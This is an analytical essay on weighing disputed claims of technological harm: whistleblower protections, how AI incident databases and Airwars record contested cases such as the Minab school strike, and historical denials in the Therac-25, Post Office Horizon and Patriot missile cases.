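The Military Whistleblower Protection Act protects US service members who report illegal conduct, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public. It covers reports made to Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command. Another law gives similar protection to employees of defence contractors, who might include an engineer at Palantir, but it excludes work for the intelligence agencies.

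Intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who normally has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The process can stall at this step. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. The Justice Department had advised that the complaint did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Intelligence staff who suffer reprisals generally can't sue and have to rely on reviews inside the government.

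None of these laws protects someone who gives classified material to a journalist. The government can prosecute that person under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. An insider with classified evidence about Maven therefore has to take it to someone with a security clearance, who may not be able to publish it.

### The warning at Uber

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving car unit, emailed executives and lawyers to warn that its test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that some backup drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained. He recommended sharply reducing the fleet and putting a second person back in each car. Five days later an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

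Amir Efrati published the email in The Information that December. Uber replied that its team was focused on returning to the road safely and would resume testing only after making safety improvements. It did not say in that reply whether managers had acted on the warning.

The email proves that Uber's managers had received a specific warning before the crash. In 2019 the NTSB found that the backup driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber's poor oversight of its drivers had contributed to the crash. Miller had therefore identified one of the contributing causes. He had not predicted the software fault that the NTSB also described, in which the system repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg and made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

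The crash rate in the NTSB's figures is also far lower than Miller's email suggests for February. Uber's cars had 37 crashes in self-driving mode over about 18 months, or about two a month, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Miller may have counted minor scrapes and damage during manual driving, so both accounts could be right.

Uber had only five days to act, so the email is weak evidence that managers deliberately ignored him. The case is also famous because someone died. To find out how well such warnings predict disasters, researchers would have to count the alarming emails that were not followed by one.

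### The Tesla files

In May 2023 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on roughly 100 gigabytes of internal Tesla data. The files listed more than 2,400 complaints about cars accelerating on their own and more than 1,500 about braking, from 2015 to March 2022. Lukasz Krupski, a former service technician in Norway, later identified himself as the source.

Handelsblatt had the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology examine the data, and the institute found no reason to doubt that it came from Tesla. Reporters also contacted customers named in the files, who confirmed their complaints.

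Tesla's lawyer blamed a "disgruntled former employee" and demanded that the newspaper delete the data. The lawyer attacked the source's motive without answering the complaints. The demand also made the files more credible, because Tesla would have had little reason to want forged data deleted.

The files would refute any claim by Tesla that it had never heard of the problem, since they include thousands of complaints it had received, but they don't show that its software caused the events. Tesla had delivered more than two million cars by then, so some complaints were likely even if the cars had no defect. In January 2021 the US car safety regulator rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in Teslas, concluding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Krupski could copy the records but had no special knowledge of why each car had accelerated.

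The leak also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Tesla told authorities in Maine that the leak had exposed the personal data of 75,735 people, including current and former employees.

### How often whistleblowers are right

There is no good estimate of how often insiders' accusations are true. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either the SEC or the companies' auditors. But the researchers had tried to exclude frivolous allegations, so their figures show how useful employees are in exposing fraud, not how often they make false accusations.

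In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. This suggests that many reports helped managers fix real problems, though it could also mean that well-run companies encourage staff to report.

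The share of reports that are confirmed depends on what is counted. NAVEX, which runs internal reporting hotlines, found that employers fully or partly confirmed about 45% of the reports they investigated in 2023. Most of those reports concerned ordinary workplace matters, and the employers were judging reports about their own organizations.

Official programmes filter reports before anyone investigates. The US Office of Special Counsel receives disclosures from federal employees and orders an investigation only if it finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing. Suppose such an office gets 1,000 disclosures and sends 50 to the agencies concerned, which confirm 35. The agencies have confirmed 70% of the cases investigated but only 3.5% of all disclosures. Neither figure shows what share of the disclosures were true, because nobody investigated the other 950 and the agencies may have wrongly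 cleared themselves in some of the 50.

Raw counts can be even less informative. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, but more than 14,000 came from two people. It paid awards to 47 people that year, mostly for older tips. Legal outcomes are also a poor guide. Gitau and colleagues note that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary, which has no bearing on whether the accusation was true.

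False accusations can do serious damage. In 2011 the carmaker Renault dismissed three executives for supposedly selling secrets, after an inquiry that began with an anonymous letter. Police found no evidence of the foreign bank accounts the executives were said to hold, and Renault apologised. Sincere insiders can also be wrong about work they did not see. A leak that describes a security flaw in detail can help attackers exploit the flaw before anyone fixes it.

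### Checking a disclosure without exposing its source

Showing a leaked document to the institution to check that it is genuine can expose the person who leaked it. In 2017 The Intercept gave the US government a copy of a secret report on Russian hacking to confirm that it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it. Logs showed that six people had done so, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. The government might have found her through the logs anyway, but the copy made the search easier.

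A safer approach is to look for other evidence of each fact in the document. In the triage case, a reporter could ask several hospitals whether they had seen heart attack patients ranked too low, or pay an independent expert to test the software. The reporter could then ask the company about the fault without mentioning the memo. Before quoting the memo, the reporter should find out how many people had access to it. Some institutions give each recipient a slightly different version, so even a short quotation can identify the source.

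A regulator can protect a source by asking for every safety test from the past year, preferably from several companies. If it demands one test report by name, the company will know that someone leaked it. Investigators can also use an anonymous inbox to test the source's access by asking for a detail that they can check against records they already hold.

Insiders can get a concern checked before they disclose anything. Koivula and Koch describe Third Opinion, a service that puts an insider's anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. Another service, Psst, stores insiders' accounts in encrypted form and can wait to contact an insider until others raise similar concerns. This may produce several independent sources where a single leak would not, though investigators would still have to check whether everyone had read the same internal memo.

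## How incident databases record contested claims

Once a disputed claim becomes public, it often ends up in an incident database. People who look up the case years later may read only the short database entry, so it matters how the entry treats a denial.

### The AI Incident Database

The human editors who run the AI Incident Database don't try to settle disputes. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the database as a record of "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm".

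Suppose a local newspaper reports the complaint about the hospital's triage software. Anyone can submit the article through a web form, and the AI Incident Database invites people to do so even if they are unsure that the event qualifies. An editor searches for an existing entry and then asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
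4. Was there real harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The third question, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, is the hardest to answer in a dispute. If the article contains only the patient's account and the hospital's denial, the editor can't know. They can judge only whether the software would have mattered if the patient is right.

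If the event qualifies, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. The guide recommends "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" for a source's claim or a pending lawsuit. If a company admits the event but disputes its cause, the editor should state the event as fact and qualify the claim about the cause. For example, an entry on Amazon's December outage could state that the outage happened and use "allegedly" only for Kiro's role. Editors can state a court's or regulator's finding as fact, but they should still call the wrongdoing "alleged" if the case settles without an admission.

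Words such as "reportedly" indicate that a claim may be unproven, but not how good the evidence is. On 21 September 2026, the AI Incident Database used "reportedly" in the titles of three recent entries with very different evidence. One was about a former police officer who had pleaded guilty to illegally searching police databases. Another relied on an indictment alleging that a man used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack. The third relied on a news story that a doctor's AI note-taker had added a false mention of drug use to a patient's record.

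Editors add later articles, lawsuits and official findings about the same event to the existing entry as further reports. If the triage software made a similar mistake at another hospital, that would be a separate incident, which editors might link to the first as a "variant".

The hospital's denial could be added to the entry as a report because it offers a different perspective. But the form has no field for a denial, and the guide's examples of an "incident response", such as investigations, corrections and compensation, don't include a denial alone. Editors rewrite the description only if new information changes the essential event, the harm or the AI's role, so the denial could appear in the attached articles but not in the title or description. When sources are equally good, editors base the entry on the earliest one that is free to read, which may predate the hospital's reply.

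Under the guide, editors should revise an entry if later reporting undermines a central claim, and they may remove it from the incident collection if nothing still supports AI's involvement. This is fair to the accused company, but it makes it harder for researchers to count failed accusations.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models instead of editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related groups a day in these steps:

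1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards events that seem irrelevant.
2. GPT-4o, a larger model, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles by highly ranked news outlets.
5. The monitor looks for similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether to merge them.

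None of the three labels means "disputed". If people have died but nobody knows whether AI contributed, "hazard" is wrong because the harm was real, and "unrelated" is unjustified because AI may have played a part. A model that has to choose will probably pick "incident".

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The models also write the summary only once, when the event enters the monitor. A denial or correction published a week later will therefore usually not appear in the entry for the original claim.

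The OECD does not verify the news stories in its AI incident monitor, and it asks readers, in a notice on each entry, not to report the information as its official view. A journalist who writes that "the OECD found" AI responsible for something is therefore misusing the monitor. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. It also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would help most with disputed cases.

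A third collection, AIAAIC, is an independent project that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so a public argument about a system can qualify even if nobody has shown that the system caused harm. This makes AIAAIC useful for finding disputes, but its totals are not comparable with those of the other two collections.

### Five entries for one strike

The Minab strike shows how the OECD's method can fail. In the entry *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War*, the model wrote that Maven had "directly contributed" to the attack and called it "a clear case of harm to people" caused by the use of an AI system. The entry still read that way on 24 November 2026. Its summary and the model's explanation did not mention that reporters had by then traced much of the error to a database that people had failed to update, that Palantir had rejected blame,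 or that the Pentagon's report was still unpublished.

The explanation begins with what "the article explicitly mentions", so the model was classifying a news story rather than the strike itself. It would probably have given the same label if Maven had played no part at Minab, because early stories about Maven and the school would have read much the same. The label has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not count as another source, since any evidence behind it is already in the articles.

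The monitor also has at least three more entries on the strike, and probably a fourth:

- The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 13 March, blames Maven's recommendations in part and gives a toll of more than 175.
- The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 18 March, blames a system that was "reportedly Claude" and gives a toll of 165 to 180.
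- The OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), dated 2 May, describes a "target recognition error" that killed more than 160 civilians in Iran. Its summary does not name the school.
- The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), dated 9 June, gives a toll of about 120 children. The model noted "uncertainty about the exact use" of Claude but labelled the event anyway.

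These four tolls add up to at least 620 deaths, although the strike killed about 157 people. The entries also differ on which AI system was involved. A reader who found only one entry would see no sign that this was unsettled, except perhaps in the June entry.

The AI Incident Database words *Incident 1492* more carefully, with a title that calls the targeting system "Purportedly AI-Enabled" and "Reportedly Implicated" in the strike. The description mentions possible reliance on outdated target data and places Maven in "the campaign's targeting workflow", but it doesn't claim that Maven picked the school.

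But the title's caution is partly misplaced, because the dispute is over whether Maven influenced this strike, and hardly anyone doubts that it uses AI. The AI Incident Database also automatically generates a line in the entry from the fields for developers, deployers and victims. The line begins with "Alleged" and then states that Palantir and Anthropic developed a system that "harmed" a long list of people, so a reader who misses the first word will take it as a finding.

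### How Airwars grades civilian harm

Airwars, the group that counted the dead at Minab, has long dealt with militaries that deny or ignore reports of harm. Its *Methodology* sets out a grading system that AI incident databases could adapt, although Airwars' own database has no field for AI's role.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A particular military has accepted responsibility for the harm |
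| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and a military was probably or certainly active nearby |
| Weak | Only one source reports it so far |
| Contested | There are competing claims about who was responsible |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, another party was most likely responsible, or there was probably no civilian harm |

Airwars's grades are provisional, and their meaning can vary between wars. Local sources in Gaza seldom name the Israeli military because they assume readers know who is doing the bombing, so Airwars grades a credible report there as "fair" if at least one source names an attacker.

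Airwars also keeps separate fields for how far the sources agree on the attacker and what the accused military says. For Minab, Airwars grades the harm "fair" and the American strike "likely", and gives the US position as "under investigation". The entry lists 225 sources and links to photographs of missile remains, which experts at the Open Source Munitions Portal identified as parts of a Tomahawk. The log of changes at the end is incomplete. The latest change it explains is from 10 September, but Airwars last updated the page on 8 October.

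Airwars grades the attack "fair", even though it has identified the 157 victims by name, because "confirmed" requires the military to accept responsibility. In July 2026, Airwars' *Civilian Casualty Archive* held 14,130 incidents, of which 423, or 3%, were confirmed, partly because militaries rarely admit harm. If an AI incident database copied this rule, a company could keep every accusation against it below the top grade by never admitting anything.

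Airwars' treatment of denials is more useful. Airwars records President Trump's denial of responsibility in its Minab entry, but the denial does not affect the strike's grade. An official admission would raise the grade from "likely" to "declared". This difference is reasonable because institutions seldom admit to things they did not do. Keeping denials out of the grade also stops a blanket denial from turning a well-documented event into a "contested" one. An AI database should still let a checkable denial affect the grade, such as one backed by logs showing that the software was switched off.

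Airwars also keeps discounted claims, 280 of them in July. It records the military's verdict separately, so researchers can count acceptances as well as rejections. Militaries had accepted 385 reports in the archive as credible and rejected 2,332, though those figures don't show how many rejections were wrong.

### Grading each part of an AI claim

An AI incident database could separately grade whether the event happened, who was responsible and what role AI played. The table does this for the Minab strike, and splits AI's role into its use in the campaign and its effect on this strike. A claim is "confirmed" if strong records or an official acknowledgement establish it, even without an admission of fault.

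| Claim | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people | Confirmed | Satellite images, video, names of the dead |
| US forces fired them | Fair | Tomahawk remains, reported findings of the military's first inquiry, the UN mission's report |
| The US military used AI to help plan strikes in the campaign | Confirmed | Public statements by commanders |
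| AI contributed to this strike | Contested | Officials told Bloomberg of an overreliance on AI; Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault; Semafor's sources blamed people |

With these grades, the title could be "Likely U.S. Strike Killed More Than 150 at Iranian School; AI's Role Disputed". Each grade would have its own sources, because hundreds of articles about the victims could otherwise make the claim about AI look well supported. A dated note would explain any change to a grade. If the Pentagon's report showed that reviewers had relied on Maven, editors could change the last grade and leave the first alone.

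Separate grades would matter even more when the military has accepted the death. In February 2024, an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from that night's strikes and sent al-Rawi's family a condolence letter. Airwars identified the casualty as al-Rawi. Its *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes what happened when reporters asked about AI.

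Soon after the strikes, Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify the more than 85 targets. Two years later, a spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process" for the strike that killed al-Rawi, and then added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was one of those the technology officer had described.

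The second statement greatly weakens the first. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and says they have not examined the technology used to select targets. If the inquiry into al-Rawi's death was similar, it would have found no sign of AI whether or not the military had used it. The death and US responsibility for it should be graded "confirmed" and AI's role "contested", because a single grade of "confirmed" for the whole entry would hide the dispute over AI's role.

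Grading takes time, so a small staff could not assess everything the OECD's monitor collects. Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) describes a partial solution, a separate library where users can see sources that researchers have linked to an event but not finished analysing. An AI database could likewise mark new entries "not yet assessed" and grade the deadliest and most disputed ones first.

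Grades also can't supply missing facts. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty in AI incident reporting is unavoidable. They suggest ways to record incidents when the causes, extent of harm or technical details are uncertain.

### What incident counts can support

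An earlier version of the same paper, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), reported a total of just over 750 incidents. By 21 September 2026, the newest entry was number 1,697. The total may be somewhat lower than that because editors retire the numbers of duplicate entries, but it still roughly doubled in two years.

AI incidents did not necessarily double as well. More people were using AI, which probably led to more harm, but journalists were also writing more about it and editors were adding old cases. One entry from September 2026, for example, concerns a police lieutenant in Kansas whose arrest a local television station had reported in October 2022.

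Changes in method can also affect the number of incidents recorded. The OECD switched its incident monitor from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024 and is still relabelling earlier events, so a jump around that date could come from the software. The monitor's current rate is also unclear, because its methodology page gives both "around 10" and "30" incidents and hazards a day, or about 3,700 and 11,000 a year.

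Comparing companies requires a *denominator*, a measure of how much people use each system. In an invented example, a database lists 90 crashes for carmaker A and 10 for carmaker B. A's cars drove 3 billion miles with driver assistance on, while B's drove 100 million:

*A: 90 ÷ 3 = 30 crashes per billion miles*

*B: 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 crashes per billion miles*

A has nine times as many entries, but B's recorded crash rate is more than three times as high. News coverage can distort the comparison further. Suppose journalists report 60% of A's crashes because A is famous, but only 20% of B's. The true totals are then 150 crashes for A and 50 for B, or 50 and 500 per billion miles, so B's crash rate is ten times A's despite its far fewer entries.

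Atherton and McGregor warn that the AI Incident Database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news. It probably underrepresents harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations, and harm that looks like ordinary administration. A wrongly stopped benefit payment may never make the news, and a company may fix a dangerous fault without telling anyone. Mandatory reports to regulators could fill some of these gaps, but governments keep many of those reports confidential. A lack of entries for a system is therefore very weak evidence that it is safe.

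The number of entries in an incident database can exceed the true number of AI incidents, because some entries describe harm that AI did not cause and others repeat the same event. The number of reports attached to an incident mostly measures how much attention it received.

The databases are better for finding and comparing cases. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They accepted the criticism that little can be learned from press reports about why systems fail, but found the collection useful for studying how companies and others respond after harm. For instance, a researcher could use it to find cases in which a company first denied AI's role and later changed its account, but not to estimate how often companies do this.

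An investigator can also search for earlier complaints about the system in dispute. If five hospitals had separately reported that the same triage software ranked heart attack patients too low, a similar new complaint would be more plausible. The investigator would need to check the underlying reports to confirm that all five hospitals had used the same version, and that the later complaints were not just prompted by news of the first.

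## Cases in which the denial proved false

Incident databases seldom record how a dispute ended, but unusually full records exist for three older disputes, over a radiotherapy machine, an accounting system and a missile. None of these systems was AI in today's sense, because their programs followed instructions written by engineers and did not learn from data. The disputes are still useful comparisons because the institution held most of the records, outsiders saw the results but not the cause, and the faults were too rare or too fast to catch easily. Like other famous cases, they can't show how often denials are false.

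### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied largely on software for protections that an earlier model had provided through hardware. In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician that the machine had burned her. A patient in Hamilton, Ontario, suffered a similar injury the next month. In December a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red parallel stripes on her hip.

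The Yakima hospital wrote to AECL at the end of January 1986. AECL replied on 24 February that the injury "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" or by operator error (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). It gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients. AECL had reason to know that this last claim was wrong, since it had modified the Yakima machine the previous September because of the accident in Hamilton.

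The hospital had little evidence of its own. Its staff ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy, which would have affected other treated areas. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes. Someone had already thrown away the trays used to shape the beam, so nobody could test them. AECL had also told the hospital that the September changes made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But AECL had never reproduced the Hamilton fault, so it could not know whether the changes had fixed the problem. The staff eventually recorded the cause as unknown.

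Two accidents in Tyler, Texas, changed the finding. In the first, on 21 March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, showed the message "Malfunction 54", and indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. The operator, who was used to such interruptions, pressed the key to continue. The patient felt burning and electric shocks, and he died five months after the accident. Later simulations suggested that a small area of his back had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed.

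AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the message. One reportedly said an overdose was impossible, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled AECL staff saying they knew of no other overdoses. AECL suggested the patient had received an electric shock instead, but an outside engineering firm found no electrical fault. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the beam burned the face of a second man, who died on 1 May.

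Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine.

Speed mattered because two parts of the program could end up with different instructions. X-ray treatment needs a much stronger electron beam than electron treatment does. The beam strikes a metal target to produce the X-rays. One part of the program set the beam's strength and then spent about eight seconds adjusting magnets. If the operator changed "x" to "e" during that time, that part missed the change, while another part moved the equipment into position for electrons. The patient could then receive the stronger beam with no target in its path, and the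 software apparently never checked that the two settings agreed.

The older Therac-20 had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew whenever new students started using that machine, and traced this to their unusual ways of editing. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam, so nobody was hurt. The error therefore contributed to the Tyler deaths, and so did AECL's decision to rely on software for protection.

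Hager disproved AECL's assurance about seven weeks after the February letter and ten months after the first injury. Correcting one error did not make the machine safe, because a different software error caused another overdose, this one fatal, at Yakima in January 1987. The program skipped a safety check whenever a counter read zero, and the counter kept returning to zero because it could hold only the numbers 0 to 255. The hospital concluded only after the second overdose that its first patient had also received one.

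The exact doses and the causes of the earliest accidents remain uncertain. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and tested the software is incomplete.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. Some soon complained of shortfalls they could not explain, where Horizon recorded more cash than they had in the till. The Post Office generally made them pay the difference. By 2015 British courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself, so it was the supposed victim, investigator and prosecutor, and it also controlled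 access to the data.

For years the Post Office replied that Horizon was "robust". Many subpostmasters recall the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. In 2015 the Post Office said that neither it nor Fujitsu could alter transactions a branch had recorded. That claim was specific, but only people with access to Fujitsu's systems could test it.

A subpostmaster usually had printouts, a till that did not match them, and a record of calls for help. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer and could not show what was wrong with the software, and he lost in 2007. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

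The law made the Post Office's prosecutions harder to defend against. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, partly because it was difficult to apply to complex systems. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. The best evidence of a fault was in error logs that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled.

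The presumption also makes it easy to confuse a system that usually works with a record that is probably correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 12,000 branches. Each year a bug creates a large false shortfall in one branch out of 2,000, and a subpostmaster steals a large sum in one branch out of 500:

*false shortfalls: 12,000 ÷ 2,000 = 6*

*thefts: 12,000 ÷ 500 = 24*

In this example, 99.95% of branches would have no such bugs in their accounts, but six of the 30 large shortfalls (20%) would be false. A court that relied on the system's general reliability could convict six innocent people a year.

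The claim that each complainant was alone began to lose credibility in May 2009, when the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters. One of them, Alan Bates, soon helped found a campaign group that brought many more together. Their accounts were much stronger evidence than repeated complaints from one branch, because people who had never met had described similar shortfalls.

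The institutions themselves held even stronger evidence. In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches, and warned in their notes that it could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon" for future discrepancies. In 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm hired by the Post Office, reported that it had so far found no system-wide problem, but that two bugs had affected 76 branches. The Post Office emphasised the first finding. In the same month as the report, a barrister advised the Post Office that its Fujitsu expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Defendants did not see that advice until 2020.

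Richard Roll, who worked in Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004, told the BBC in 2015 that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. His knowledge was direct but more than ten years old, and Fujitsu had introduced a new version of Horizon in 2010. He could therefore refute the claim that such access had never existed, but not say what had happened in any particular branch. When he repeated his account in court in 2019, a Fujitsu witness who had first rejected it had to correct his own evidence on remote access.

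Bates and 554 other claimants had sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions (Fraser 2019, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*). An appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, lists the bugs and the years in which they occurred. Fraser compared the Post Office's position to maintaining that the earth is flat. Days before the ruling, the Post Office had agreed to settle for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs.

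That judgment came about 20 years after the first complaints. It established that Horizon could create false shortfalls, not that it had created every shortfall in dispute. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions but upheld three in which it found that Horizon data had not been essential to the prosecution. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more without examining each case. The government accepted the risk of clearing some guilty people because reviewing the cases one by one would have left innocent people waiting for years.

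A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found that 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The volume focused on the human cost and compensation, and left most questions of individual blame for later.

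Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in January 2025 on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software. Any replacement rule has to address the original difficulty that courts can't hold a technical inquiry into every till receipt. A more practical rule might require the prosecution to disclose known bugs and error logs whenever its case depends on a disputed computer record.

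### The Patriot missile

During the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missiles were fired to intercept the modified Scud missiles that Iraq launched at Israel and Saudi Arabia. In an article from the winter of 1991–92, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the Patriot had been far less successful than the US Army said.

*Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) collects officials' confident early statements about the Patriot missile. On 30 January 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf said, "of 33 engaged, there have been 33 destroyed". In February President George H. W. Bush said that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, and in March the Army told Congress that they had intercepted 45 of 47. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues,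 1999) describes how the official interception rate fell after that.

| Date | Official success rate |
|---|---|
| January 1991 | 100% |
| March 1991 | 96% |
| May 1991 | 69% |
| April 1992 | 59% |

Even the last figure included a few Scuds that the Army said had been diverted or had exploded only weakly. When it issued that figure, the Army was highly confident that Patriots had destroyed the warheads of only about 25% of the Scuds they engaged. None of the rates counted Scuds at which no Patriot was fired. One such Scud killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran on 25 February 1991, after a software error made a Patriot battery search for it in the wrong place.

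The evidence available during the war was misleading. Television viewers saw explosions, but a Patriot is designed to explode near its target and can destroy itself after a miss. The operator's screen showed a "probable kill" if the Patriot exploded where the computer expected the target to be. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the computer would record success even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy the warhead. Many Scuds broke up as they fell, so some Patriots chased debris.

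Better records were scarce. The Army did not routinely attach data recorders to the Patriot's control units, apparently because it feared they might cause malfunctions. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer inspected the sites of about a third of the engagements, often after workers had filled the craters. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), a statement to Congress from its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), said that the engineer's draft report assumed a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage on the ground. But some units had never looked for damage. A photograph that was supposed to show a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

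Postol and his colleague George Lewis examined television footage. A Scud moved about 70 metres between video frames, while a Patriot had to explode within roughly 10 metres to have a good chance of destroying the warhead. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who defended the Patriot, argued that the video would therefore make a successful interception look like a late explosion behind the Scud.

Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, dealt with this problem by looking only for large misses. They measured the gap between the explosion and the Scud in the first frame that showed both, and divided it by the distance that the Scud moved between frames. Call the result *n*. Since the Scud could have moved no more than one frame's distance after the explosion, the real miss was at least:

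*(n − 1) × 70 metres*

An attempt counted as a clear miss only if *n* was about three or more, which means a miss of at least 140 metres. In one attempt over Riyadh on 26 January 1991, *n* was about nine, so the Patriot missed by at least 560 metres. If the explosion was close to the Scud's path, filming from an angle makes both distances look shorter by the same proportion, so the calculation still holds. If the explosion was far from the path, the Patriot missed whatever the camera angle.

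Lewis and Postol studied 33 Patriot attempts to intercept 18 Scuds and found no clear evidence that the Patriots had destroyed any warheads. When a fireball covered the Scud, they followed the leading object to the ground and looked for the flash of an exploding warhead.

The Army and its supporters also objected that the cameras showed no depth, that their locations were often unknown, and that editors might have spliced shots from different engagements. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) also concluded that the videos could not show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed. But the auditors relied on interviews with experts, some from the Army and industry, and did not do their own technical review of the videos.

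Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists, later examined the objections in detail and found most of them unpersuasive. The critics were right that a video can't give an exact miss distance, but Lewis and Postol did not need an exact distance to recognise a miss of hundreds of metres. The physicists did not measure the tapes themselves, so their review supports the method more than it supports every result.

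Congress's auditors, the GAO, reached their best-known finding without relying on the videos. Their report *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) examined the cases in which the Army was most confident. It found strong evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead, such as Patriot fragments or fragment holes in a recovered Scud, in only about 9% of engagements. Sullivan and colleagues put this at about four of 44. Another 16% had weaker support, such as data showing that a Patriot had come close.

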